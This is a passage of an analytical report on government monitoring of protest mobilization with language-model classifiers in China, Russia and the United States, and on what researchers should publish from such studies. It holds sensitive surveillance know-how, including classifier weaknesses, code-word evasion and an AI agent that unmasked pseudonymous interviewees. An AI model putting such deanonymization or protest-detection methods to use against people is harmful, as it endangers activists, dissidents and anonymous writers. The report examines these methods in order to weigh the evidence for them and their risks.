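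None of these matches concerns the monitoring itself. In one report, the user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also claimed that police in China had arrested and interrogated a young woman on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI does not identify the woman or explain how police found the tweet, so there is no reason to attribute the arrest to a language model.

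In the case OpenAI published in June 2026, some users asked ChatGPT for public opinion risk assessments about protests, petitioning (taking complaints to higher authorities) and crowd movements in Shanghai. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, although OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. They also asked for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it.

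These cases are not evidence of how common such tools are, because OpenAI sees only what people type into its products. It will mostly see sales pitches, proposals and paperwork, and it will miss an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI also has an interest in publicizing Chinese abuses, since its October 2025 account presents the bans as part of a case for "democratic AI" against China's version. However, the accounts are more credible because OpenAI states what it could not verify.

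### The leaked classification dataset

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of about 133,000 examples that seemed intended for a Chinese censorship model. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found the data on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) lists political satire, corruption, Taiwan and labour disputes among the sensitive subjects.

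Each article came with an instruction that told a language model to act as a data annotator and assign the article to one of 38 categories. China Media Project tried the instruction on Baidu's Ernie Bot, which returned a category in a format that other programs can read. Researchers also use this method, which is called zero-shot classification.

The instruction gave the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included "livelihood contradictions" and emergencies, which would cover many of the grievances behind local protests. But these categories sort posts by subject rather than by level of participation, so a news report about unpaid wages and a call to strike over them could easily receive the same label. Whoever designed the system evidently wanted to know what people were discussing, which would help catch a scandal early but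 would not separate organizers from commentators.

The instruction gives the purpose as "public opinion monitoring services", so calling this a censorship model is an inference. Such services can lead to deletions, but they also produce reports for officials. The labels may also have been training data for another model. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes the Berkeley researcher Xiao Qiang, who predicts that a model trained on these instructions would make state control of information more efficient and precise. Nobody has established who made the dataset, and although it was on Baidu's server, it may belong to a customer.

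The dataset is therefore strong evidence that someone in China was building a language-model classifier for political content, but it doesn't prove that the state bought or deployed it. It still deserves more weight than the "probe" from October 2025, because outsiders could inspect the data and run the instruction themselves.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues that repression inherently weakens such systems because people censor themselves or write in code, which leaves fewer examples of dissent for training. Human reviewers therefore still decide the ambiguous cases. The argument is strongest for classifiers trained on local posts. General language models have also been trained on a great deal of political writing from elsewhere, although Law cites simulations in which adding foreign data did not make up for the shortage of local examples. Law advises Chinese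 people on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language. This may protect people inside China, but it also makes the writer's posts easier to classify.

### The people who kept a public list of protests

The consequences are much better documented for Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, the couple whose list of protests Zhang and Pan later used to train CASM. They published the list daily under the name "Not News". China Labour Bulletin's *Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu* (2017) recounts that on 16 June 2016, in Dali, Li was thrown into a car with a black hood over her head. Lu was taken the same day while buying groceries.

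Prosecutors indicted them together in March 2017. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Lu Yuyu (卢昱宇)* lists the charge against both as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public order offence. The charge probably applied to their online work because China's highest court and prosecutors had extended the idea of a public space to the internet in a 2013 interpretation. On 3 August 2017, a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison for documenting protests, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China sentences journalist Lu Yuyu to four years in prison* (2017).

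Lu's lawyer called the sentence unreasonable and argued that Lu was not guilty, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Protest Blogger, Researcher For Four Years on Public Order Charges*. Lu had refused food and water to protest alleged mistreatment in detention. A higher court upheld the sentence that September, Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese court upholds 4 year jail term* (2017) reports.

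This case documents a specific consequence, with named people, a charge and a court judgment. The state punished the couple for measuring protest rather than for taking part in it, and they published openly, so the police did not need AI to notice them. The case is therefore not an example of a classifier finding protesters. It is most relevant to researchers who work with people in China, because a colleague who collects or checks reports of protests there could face the same charge.

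### What Russia's internet regulator built

For Russia, two leaks reveal much more about the daily work of monitoring. The first came from the regional office in Bashkortostan of Roskomnadzor, the agency that regulates and censors the Russian internet. Meduza's *The hunt for 'antimilitarism'* (2022) analysed hundreds of gigabytes of the leaked data. Since 2020, Roskomnadzor had been sending daily reports on "the destabilization of Russian society" to police, security bodies and regional governments. Staff looked for "hotbeds of tension" under a fixed list of headings, which included opposition activity and, well before the invasion of Ukraine, "anti-militarism". Many headings in the reports were blank because there was nothing to record.

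The second leak was far larger. In November 2022, the Belarusian hacker group Cyberpartisans announced that it had broken into the General Radio Frequency Center (GRFC), a part of Roskomnadzor whose stated main job is to manage radio frequencies. The Russian investigative outlet IStories and its partners received more than two million documents, images and emails. The table follows IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* and *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (both 2023).

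| System | Task | State in the leaked files |
|---|---|---|
| MASM | Searches social networks for set subjects, including anti-war demonstrations | In use on six platforms, with staff checking the results |
| Office of Operational Interaction | Carries messages and reports between censors, prosecutors, police and security services | In use, with over 1,000 people registered by August 2021 |
| MIR | Finds banned content in text with neural networks and predicts its spread | Largely unfinished |
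| Oculus | Finds banned images and video, including protests | Demonstrated as a mock-up, with no results shown for protests |
| Vepr ("boar") | Forecasts which subjects will cause unrest | Planned for the end of 2024 |

Officials actually used the simpler systems. Meduza had described the Office of Operational Interaction as an automated monitoring system, but in the later leak it looks more like a messaging app for sending reports that people had written. GRFC staff found posts by keyword search, by hand, and with a commercial service called Brand Analytics. One employee reported in 2022 that she prepared at least 100 records of suspected violations a day. There was sometimes little enough text for a person to read it all. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023) describes spreadsheets with about 1,700 posts and comments about "mobilization", which here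 means the call-up of soldiers.

Even so, the staff measured protest sentiment and compiled reports on it for every federal district, including information about upcoming protests and the "measures taken" against them. They told the presidential administration about local actions such as a rally against hospital cuts in the town of Shadrinsk. The day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, they started an automated search for calls to "illegal rallies" about the war. This is clear evidence of deployment, and the automated search specifically targeted calls to action. The published findings contain no indication that this search used a language model.

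The GRFC had wanted something more capable, and its specialists labelled examples of calls for "riots" to train a neural network. The leaked files contain no evidence that the network could find such calls. According to an internal presentation from January 2022, human reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the network's flags for drugs, but only 14 percent for Islamic State and 20 percent for Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group. The rates for keyword lists were higher, at 78, 27 and 30 percent, although the comparison is rough because the network seems to have worked on search results and the keyword lists on social networks.

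Vepr was also supposed to predict how discontent would spread. Its technical documents justify this by citing the Soviet reforms of the 1980s, when "sleeping" sources of tension grew quickly once someone promoted them. They recommend acting against the people who spread information rather than those who read it. A machine-learning expert who had taken part in the GRFC's meetings told IStories that a coin flip might predict unrest better. The expert also thought automated censorship would cost far more than hiring several hundred poorly paid moderators.

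The objection about cost has since weakened, because an open-weight model on a laptop can now do much of the labelling that once required a team of engineers. It is uncertain whether Russia has taken advantage of this. The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* predicted that Vepr would miss its deadline because sanctions had made it hard to attract specialists. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin is intensifying digital repression* claims that Vepr and Oculus are in use and about 60 percent effective. This is only a claim of deployment, because Ukraine is at war with Russia and "effective" could refer to precision, recall or something else.

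Evidence about individuals comes mainly from a *New York Times* investigation of leaked Roskomnadzor files. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, *Russia's Internet Censor is Also a Surveillance Machine*, the agency compiled dossiers on critics, tried to unmask anonymous accounts and passed details to security agencies. Some of these people were later arrested, and others fled the country. The dossiers are evidence that the agency used surveillance against named individuals. They may well have led to the arrests, but the summary doesn't establish this for any particular person or report that a classifier identified any of these people.

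Roskomnadzor did not answer questions from Meduza or IStories. The GRFC confirmed the hack but said that the hackers had not reached classified information or critical infrastructure, which is not a denial that the documents are genuine. The Bell reports that the search company Yandex denied doing Roskomnadzor any favours. But in the leaked correspondence that IStories describes, the GRFC asked Yandex to let it use more search queries for monitoring, and Yandex agreed.

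## Judging the risk of repression: documented use in the United States

American agencies publish many of their contract requests and privacy assessments, and people can sue for the release of more records. These records are good evidence of what agencies want to buy and how they justify it, but they contain much less about what the software found or what officials did next. There is no public evidence in any of the cases below that a language model picked out a person whom officials then arrested.

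### Protest keywords, 2017–2024

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes an early case in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration agency, used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont. ICE also used it to locate members for arrest and to compile dossiers on their activities and social circles. Two ICE divisions jointly planned the March 2017 arrest of two prominent activists. Migrant Justice sued, and ICE, which denied that it targets people for their activism, settled in 2020 for $100,000. On the scale used for China and Russia, this is a traced consequence. The group was small and campaigned openly, so agents could read its posts without any advanced software.

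Watching larger movements requires a filter, and for years that filter was a list of keywords. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *Social Media Monitoring*, Los Angeles police monitored terms such as "#BLMLA" and "#SayHerName", and watched the accounts of protesters and journalists after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

The Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail, did something similar nationally. In April 2021, Yahoo News published a bulletin that the service's Internet Covert Operations Program had sent to other agencies the month before. Analysts had noted that people were sharing the times and places of rallies planned for 20 March on platforms including Parler and Telegram. They included a screenshot of two Parler users talking about using the event to fight, but added that they had no intelligence to suggest the threats were genuine.

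The service said it reviews public posts to protect postal workers and the mail. Its inspector general found in March 2022 that some searches from February to April 2021 had exceeded its legal authority, because search terms such as "protest" had no connection to the mail. The service disputed this. The bulletin is evidence that the monitoring was in use, though nobody has linked it to action against a particular person. The software only had to match words, and analysts decided which posts looked threatening.

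Dataminr, a company that sells alerts about breaking events, does more of the sorting automatically. In March 2025, The Intercept reported on emails showing that Dataminr had alerted Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024, many of them about the war in Gaza. At least a dozen alerts arrived before the protest took place. The software had to recognize that a post described or announced an event, which doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Dataminr uses machine learning, but the emails don't show whether a language model produced these alerts, or that the alerts influenced any of the hundreds of arrests police made at Gaza protests in southern California. Dataminr has described its product as news rather than surveillance, which is a fairer description of an alert about a blocked road than of advance notice that students plan to gather on a campus.

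### Student visas

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas. Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke". They did not name the model or publish any test of it, so its capability is only claimed. The task is also much harder than Dataminr's, because the program has to infer an attitude, and people may disagree about whether a slogan at a Gaza march expresses sympathy with Hamas.

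Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the revocations by arguing that a visa is a privilege that the government may withdraw from supporters of terrorism. Two academic associations sued, and the trial in Boston in July 2025 revealed how officials had found many of their targets. An ICE intelligence official testified that his team had been given more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel, and had written 100 to 200 reports. One report was about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student whom ICE held for six weeks. She had co-written an article about Gaza in her university's newspaper.

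Government lawyers denied that there was a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that there was, and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In January 2026 he gave noncitizen members of the two associations some protection against retaliatory changes to their immigration status. The case documents real consequences for named people, but these resulted from a list that activists had compiled and reports that analysts had written, so a better or worse classifier would have made little difference to Öztürk.

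In October 2025, three unions sued separately over the monitoring itself, arguing that it punishes particular viewpoints and had led members to stop posting. Screening has expanded. Borderless Magazine's *ICE Can Access Your Social Media. Here’s What To Know* (2026) reports that the government now reviews the accounts of applicants for H-1B work visas as well as students, and tells visa applicants to make their profiles public. Officials also proposed collecting account names from more than three million people a year who apply for immigration benefits, according to an objection the Brennan Center (2025) filed.

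### A police bulletin on data centres

In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (June 2026) published a bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre within the Philadelphia police where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The centre's analysts wrote in December 2025 that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Their evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

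The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) also mentions more worrying posts, in which users discussed visiting data centres with explosives. The analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack a site near Philadelphia. They also listed protests and "more disruptive First Amendment activity" alongside vandalism as forms the opposition might take. The four-level scale of participation distinguishes wishing that a building would burn down from announcing a plan to burn it, but the analysts cited both kinds of post as evidence of the same threat.

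The Philadelphia police may not have scanned social media themselves for this bulletin. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which could not independently verify the document, the analysts cited news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. They may have been repeating what federal analysts had found. Neither news report names a language model or any other software. A police spokesman said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as a crime.

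The bulletin is evidence of deployment, since analysts used posts in a warning that other agencies received. Nobody has traced an arrest to it, but an extremist label can have effects outside the agency that applied it. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023) found that authorities in Georgia obtained at least 17 arrest warrants by swearing that DHS had classified a movement against an Atlanta police training centre as domestic violent extremists, which DHS had never done. A false positive in a shared bulletin could spread in the same way and look better supported each time an agency repeated it. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes According to Internal Alert* mentions that WIRED had obtained further reports on "anti-tech extremists" written by the FBI, DHS and fusion centres.

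### What ICE asked for

ICE's monitoring is the most fully documented. The table draws on HigherGov's contract record, *70CMSW20C00000001*, ICE's statement of objectives, and The Independent for the date of that statement. It also draws on *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), a notice from ICE to companies, and Maxwell's *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (2026).

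| Date | Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Contract with the company Barbaricum for threat monitoring | Purchase, $6.0 million by September 2025 |
| November 2024 | Statement of objectives for a successor contract | Claimed capability: a list of what ICE wanted |
| June 2025 | Notice asking small companies whether they could do the work | Continued interest, but no purchase |
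| August 2025 | Privacy assessment | Official approval for monitoring by two ICE offices |

ICE posted the statement of objectives shortly after Donald Trump's election but before he took office. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) found it nearly identical to a document from 2020. Much of the text is probably older than that, because the platforms ICE listed include Vine and StumbleUpon, which closed years ago. The programme therefore spans administrations of both parties and was not designed around language models, which the statement does not mention.

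ICE wanted the contractor to "monitor and analyze all social media activities" in real time and to send a report by 11 a.m. each day, even when there was nothing to report. The contractor would protect at least 12 senior leaders, 15 specific employees, operations or facilities, and 100 more general targets. It would classify posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative, and count the "total number of negative references to ICE". For people who made threats, it would look for a "proclivity for violence" and, separately, for signs that they might carry out a threat, such as empathy with a group that has violent tendencies. It would also supply psychological profiles, locations, deleted messages and, if it could find them, names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

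Measuring sentiment is different from detecting threats or calls to action. A sentiment classifier would count "ICE took my neighbour and his children are alone" as negative, although it threatens nobody. It might well label "see you all outside the ICE office on Saturday" neutral, although that post is a call to action. The number of negative references to ICE will mostly rise and fall with the news. ICE could reasonably use that count as background, for example to see whether threats are growing faster than discussion of the agency as a whole. But the count has little value for finding dangerous people, and if it were published or leaked, critics would have good reason to think that ICE was monitoring criticism itself.

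ICE also barred the contractor from entering restricted accounts, getting around technical barriers, interacting with the people it watches or impersonating a real person. Some of the tasks would be hard to do under these rules, such as finding out which websites someone visited before making a threat, because public posts seldom reveal that. The contractor must submit a quality control plan, but ICE set no maximum for false alarms and did not ask how many flagged people turned out to be harmless. Because threats are rare among posts about ICE, most of the flags from even a very accurate classifier could be wrong.

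The contract record shows that Barbaricum billed for the equivalent of two to four full-time workers a year, with a peak of about 7,500 hours in 2021. If its staff had spent all those hours reading one post every ten seconds, they would have read 2.7 million posts, far fewer than people publish on the big platforms in a day. Either software must have discarded nearly everything before a person looked, or covering "all social media activities" was only ever an ambition. The billing shows that ICE bought a service and that people worked on it, but not what they found. The contract ended in September 2025, though ICE may have continued the work by other means.

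That same month, ICE bought access to software from Zignal Labs, whose tools the postal programme had also used. The Lever reported that the deal was worth $5.7 million and that Zignal claims in its advertising that it can analyse more than eight billion posts a day with machine learning.

### From monitoring threats to finding people

The Christian Science Monitor and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled many of these documents in an investigation published on 1 December 2026. *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (lamplighter, 2026), a post on the site Drudge Retort, reproduces part of the Monitor's article. The August 2025 privacy assessment allows two ICE units, Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility, to monitor public posts continuously, take screenshots and write daily intelligence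 reports. ICE says the purpose is to find threats and activities that could disrupt its lawful work, and it will not notify the people whose posts it collects. "Disrupt" is broad enough to cover a crowd that blocks a van and, arguably, a post that tells neighbours where agents are.

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, told the Monitor that threats to agents could not justify "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information". The investigation shows that ICE approved such monitoring, but it is weaker evidence that ICE now carries out all the monitoring it approved.

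Maxwell recounts that in June 2026 two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos, at a New York polling site where she was working. They gave her a written warning about a post that identified Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to delete the post and sign the notice, and she refused. DHS later said she had published Ross's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged and has requested the records behind the warning.

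The visit is easier to defend if DHS is right about the address, since publishing it could endanger Ross and his family. By Gonyea's account, armed officials warned someone for naming a public employee in a matter of public interest. In both versions, agents acted because of a post, but nothing published so far shows how they found it. A contractor's software might have flagged it, or Ross or a colleague might have reported it. The records Gonyea requested could settle how agents found the post, and therefore whether the case belongs in the highest grade of evidence for automated monitoring.

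In a separate plan, the October 2025 draft *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract*, ICE describes a recurring need for analysts to help identify and locate people it wants to deport. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* quotes ICE's aim of obtaining "real-time and mission critical person-specific information" such as addresses, vehicles and associates. Contractors could also investigate relatives and coworkers, according to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*. WIRED, which first reported the request, wrote that ICE also asked companies how they would use AI.

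This was a request for information, not a purchase, but it is the plan in which a language model could help ICE most. Searching millions of posts for a dangerous stranger runs into the problem of rare categories. Here ICE would start with a name, and a model would have to find a workplace or a street in a few hundred posts by that person and their relatives. Mistakes would do ICE little harm, because an agent can check an address before acting on it, but they might do more harm to the people who happen to live there.

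### Does monitoring prevent violence?

The threats that agencies cite are real. In September 2025 a gunman fired on ICE's office in Dallas and killed two detainees. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials in disputes over data centres. Some attackers announce their intentions online. In September 2017 a YouTube user told the FBI about a comment in which someone using the name "nikolas cruz" wrote that he would become a professional school shooter. Five months later Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

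It is harder to judge how much the threat has grown. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* describes a press release in which DHS claimed an 8,000 percent increase in death threats against ICE officers and gave four examples, at least one of them ambiguous. Without a starting number, this could mean a rise from one threat to 81, or from 100 to 8,100.

To establish that broad monitoring reduces a threat, even a real and growing one, an agency would have to show that its monitoring found a post nobody had reported, that the writer was preparing an attack, and that officials stopped the attack as a result. None of the agencies in these cases has published such an example in its defence. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* notes that DHS officials rarely discuss whether their programmes work. In 2017, the department's inspector general reported that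 its pilot programmes for screening applicants' social media lacked criteria for measuring success.

Independent reviews are also discouraging. In 2012, Senate investigators examined more than a year of fusion centre reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The investigation covered all kinds of intelligence, not just social media, and DHS called it outdated and flawed. In 2023, the majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee concluded that the FBI and DHS had failed to act on many warnings they received before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, including posts that Parler had passed on. In that case and in Parkland, officials already had the crucial posts, and collecting more would have given them more to sort through.

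Monitoring public posts also misses people who plan in private. On 4 July 2025, while Barbaricum was still under contract, someone in a group outside an ICE detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, shot and wounded a police officer. Prosecutors said members of the group had coordinated through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

These are famous failures, and a successful intervention may leave no public trace. Agencies also have reasons to keep their methods secret, but without revealing them they could publish how many people they flagged, how many they investigated, how many a court convicted, and how many of those cases began with monitoring rather than a tip. In its statement of objectives, ICE asks for counts of threats by type and of negative references, but for none of these outcomes. On the available evidence, it is reasonable to watch for explicit threats against named officials, who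 are few and easy to search for by name, but the case for scoring everyone's opinion of the agency is much weaker.

### People who know they are being watched

According to the Monitor's article, ICE's privacy assessment indicates that people can keep the agency from monitoring their posts only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts. NYU Law (2025), objecting to the collection of immigrants' account names, argues that this kind of surveillance chills speech. The evidence on whether it does, and by how much, is more limited than either side tends to suggest.

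The most cited study, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, concerns reading rather than posting. Penney examined Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by the National Security Agency. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related words on a list the Department of Homeland Security used for monitoring social media. Views of these articles fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, while comparison articles showed no similar drop. This is strong evidence that some people avoided sensitive subjects. People may be slower to give up posting, however, because a public post brings approval and attention from others, while other people don't see who reads a Wikipedia page.

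In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff tested 255 people's willingness to speak. All of them saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, and a randomly chosen group first read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. Among people who read the reminder and thought such surveillance was justified, those who believed they held a minority opinion were less willing to express it. Random assignment is a strength of the study, but Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do. The effect also depended on what they thought of surveillance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the public as a whole would hold back.

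Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied actual posts under much harsher conditions, analysing more than 300 million tweets to see what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned prominent critics. Those imprisoned criticized the government less after their release, but their followers criticized it more, and other prominent critics continued to speak out. So repression can silence its direct targets and still increase total dissent online. Saudi arrests are far more visible than a contractor reading posts in Virginia, though, and a monitoring programme that people don't know about may not frighten or anger anyone until a newspaper reports it.

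Monitoring can distort a measure of mobilization if it changes what people post without changing their plans. Suppose that 1,000 people a week post calls to protest against ICE, and that a classifier with a recall of 0.80 finds 800 of them. After news of the monitoring, 200 of the 1,000 people stop posting and many of the others turn to hints, so recall falls to 0.60. The classifier now finds 480 calls, 40 percent fewer than before, although the same 1,000 people may still be urging their friends, in person or on Signal, to come. If annotators understand the hints, a new hand-labelled sample would reveal the lower recall and bring the estimate back up to 800, but no correction based on public posts can recover the 200 people who stopped posting.

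Fear can also make a movement look more or less violent than it is. Suppose 900 people each post a peaceful call and 100 each post a threat, so threats make up 10 percent of posts. The peaceful group is probably more cautious, so suppose fear stops 40 percent of them from posting but only 10 percent of those making threats. That leaves 540 peaceful posts and 90 threats, and the share of threats rises to 14 percent. A monthly report would show a shrinking movement that was becoming more violent, and an agency might take this as proof that it needed more monitoring. If the people planning violence are the first to go private, the movement looks more peaceful than it is.

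Noncitizens have the most to lose from a post, so fear is especially likely to distort comparisons between them and citizens. If a study found fewer calls to action among foreign students than among American students after March 2025, the difference might reflect fear of losing a visa. Researchers could test this by asking the same people, before and after an announcement of monitoring, what they post, what they have deleted and which protests they attended, although frightened people may also refuse to answer a survey. They could also compare posts with crowd counts. If online calls fall after news of monitoring but attendance holds steady, people have probably changed where they organize. Using a model to infer which accounts belong to noncitizens, and then checking which stopped posting, would produce the kind of list that noncitizens fear.

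## Deciding what to publish: data, labels, models or totals

A team that has measured mobilization could publish anything from the original posts to a chart of monthly totals. Other researchers need enough to check the work, and they often get too little. Desai and colleagues examined 50 language-model measurements and found only six with an explanation of how the researchers turned the model's written answers into numbers or categories. But some of what a team publishes could help a security service find people, and the team can't take back a file once others have copied it.

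### What each item adds

The risk of publishing an item depends on what it would add to what a security service already has or could make in a few weeks.

| Item | Who gains | What a service could not easily make itself | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw posts | Researchers who want to recode them | Copies of posts that users have since deleted | Writers and the people they mention |
| User identifiers | Researchers who follow the same people over time | Records of old memberships and contacts | Every account holder, including those wrongly flagged |
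| Keyword lists | Teams repeating the search | Current slang and code words | People who use code words to avoid a filter |
| Labelled examples | Teams training or testing a classifier | Judgements by people who know the movement | Writers, and others who use the same phrases later |
| Annotation guidelines | Anyone who wants to know what the team counted | Very little, unless they explain coded language | Usually nobody |
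| Code | People checking for errors | Little for training scripts, more for tools that match identities | People whose accounts such a tool could match |
| Trained models | Researchers without labels or much computing power | Speed and accuracy in a particular language or movement | People who write in that language or movement |
| Regional or daily totals | Journalists, movements and the public | Figures based on deleted posts or inferred locations | Members of small groups, or a whole town |

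Guidelines are usually the safest item to publish because they mostly explain how to apply ordinary words. But if supporters have started calling their marches "picnics", a censor could learn what to search for from one line in the guidelines. The risk of releasing code varies. Publishing a script that trains a classifier adds little risk because others could easily write their own. But Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, exact prompts and tool settings because other people could use them to unmask pseudonymous accounts.

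### Posts without user names

Removing the user name from a post does little if a search for its text leads back to the account. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, used three search services to try to trace the sources quoted in 22 research reports. Three of the reports quoted Reddit users word for word, and 19 had reworded the quotations to protect them. Reagle located sources from all three verbatim reports and from 11 of the 19 reworded ones (*Reddit Research Ethics*, 2023). Rewording can work, but a team needs to test it by searching for the original posts.

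Few research teams disguise the posts they quote. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* cites a survey of 727 Reddit studies, in which 28.5 percent quoted users directly, 2.5 percent tried to disguise the quotations, and about 9 percent printed identifiable user names.

Anyone who finds the account through a search can also read everything else the person has posted there, which may be enough to work out a real name. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built cost between $1 and $4 per profile to run. They also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. From 33 transcripts, the agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. A three-sentence Reddit comment contains far fewer clues than an interview about someone's research, so it is much safer if no search can find its source.

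A user who deletes a post after a friend's arrest can't delete it from copies of a published dataset that other people have already downloaded. Some teams therefore publish only the posts' identification numbers, which other researchers use to download whatever is still online. This keeps deleted posts out of later downloads, but each number still leads to an account. If the file also labels which posts are calls to action, police could use it as a list of suspects.

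### Two release decisions

Rogers and colleagues chose not to release their Russian posts. Eight years after the Bolotnaya protests, people were again protesting for fair elections and against corruption, many of the same politicians were involved, and police had just made hundreds of arrests. The researchers feared that the data could help to censor the new protests. Their agreement with the data's owner, the New Media Center in Moscow, also barred them from publishing it, so we can't tell whether they would have withheld the posts for ethical reasons alone.

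Besides text, the full dataset covered 476 protest groups with 221,813 members and recorded which users had liked the groups' posts. Russian authorities could have obtained some of this elsewhere, because the search company Yandex had compiled the list of groups and Russian law required social networks to store user activity for six months. But an archive from 2014 might include memberships and likes that had since disappeared from the network. That possibility was a stronger reason to withhold the data than the 871 labelled posts were.

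Rogers and her colleagues offered their annotation guidelines only to researchers who asked. The restriction probably protects few people, since the paper describes the types of call and prints a translated example of each. In one example, the writer names a friend and says when the two of them will put up leaflets. An invented example would have explained the category just as well.

Pera and Aiello removed user names and account numbers from their Reddit data and openly released the labelled comments, codebook, code and trained models. Other teams have benefited from the release, including the one that found the level classifier was weak on podcasts. In their ethics statement, Pera and Aiello mention that people might misuse the method for misinformation or propaganda. They don't mention surveillance, which is a more direct use of a tool that sorts posts by whether the writer plans to act.

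The models are general and the comments are in English, so the release adds little to what a security service could do. The comments deserve more caution, because a search might lead to some of the writers if the original wording was kept, as it normally is in training data. The test set has about 20 comments from each of the 42 communities, which include r/runaway and four that Reddit has since banned or that have gone private. For a teenager who has left home, being found by a relative may be a greater danger than being found by a government.

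### Does withholding a model achieve anything?

The argument against withholding a trained model is that a security service can easily find a substitute, so withholding it mainly hurts researchers. Given only written instructions, Llama 3 8B detected participation better than Pera and Aiello's trained RoBERTa classifier, and the model named most often in the Qianyue code that OpenAI described was also an 8B model.

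The substitute was worse at finding calls to action, which a service looking for planned protests would probably want most. Given only instructions, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.51 for calls, compared with 0.62 for Pera and Aiello's two trained RoBERTa models. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since the test set contained only 39 calls, and a newer general model might close the gap. RoBERTa is also about 100 times faster, but a government can buy more computers or train its own small, fast classifier on a general model's labels.

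A service can also pay people to label posts. Rogers and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 posts, which would take 75 hours at Pera and Aiello's rate of 90 seconds a label. Zhang's *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (2026) describes researchers linked to Chinese law enforcement who studied the dark web, collecting their own data and building tools to classify illegal material. A similar team could label protest posts. A service could also use a hosted model. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused Anthropic's Claude until the company disrupted the operation.

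Local knowledge is harder to replace. If a movement uses "picnic" to mean a march, a general model is unlikely to recognize it, and a labeller in a distant capital may not know it either. Examples labelled by people close to the movement would reveal such meanings to a security service, and a list of the accounts that organize local events would save it months of searching. Domestic police may get the same knowledge from informers, so publishing it probably helps a service most when it is watching exiles abroad or speakers of a minority language. Slang often goes out of date within months, but a list of organizers may stay useful for years.

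Withholding a general English classifier therefore protects few people. Withholding a model trained on the posts of one active movement makes more sense, especially if the posts are in a language that general models handle badly. A team should also check whether its model can generate text. A fine-tuned Llama model may repeat passages from its training data, so releasing it could also reveal some of the posts.

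### Gated access and delayed release

With gated access, people apply to the team, say who they are and what they plan to do, and accept conditions. The team may then send them the files or, more cautiously, keep the files on its own server, let approved researchers run their analyses there, and check that they take away only totals. Using a server protects the posts better, but somebody has to pay for it and read the applications. Gated access also excludes people with good reasons for access, such as an independent journalist or a student from a university the team doesn't know.

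A rule that admits all academics would not keep the police out. The dark web project, for example, involved the Criminal Investigation Police University of China. The team needs to ask who funds the applicant and who else will see the results, though it can't be sure the answers are true.

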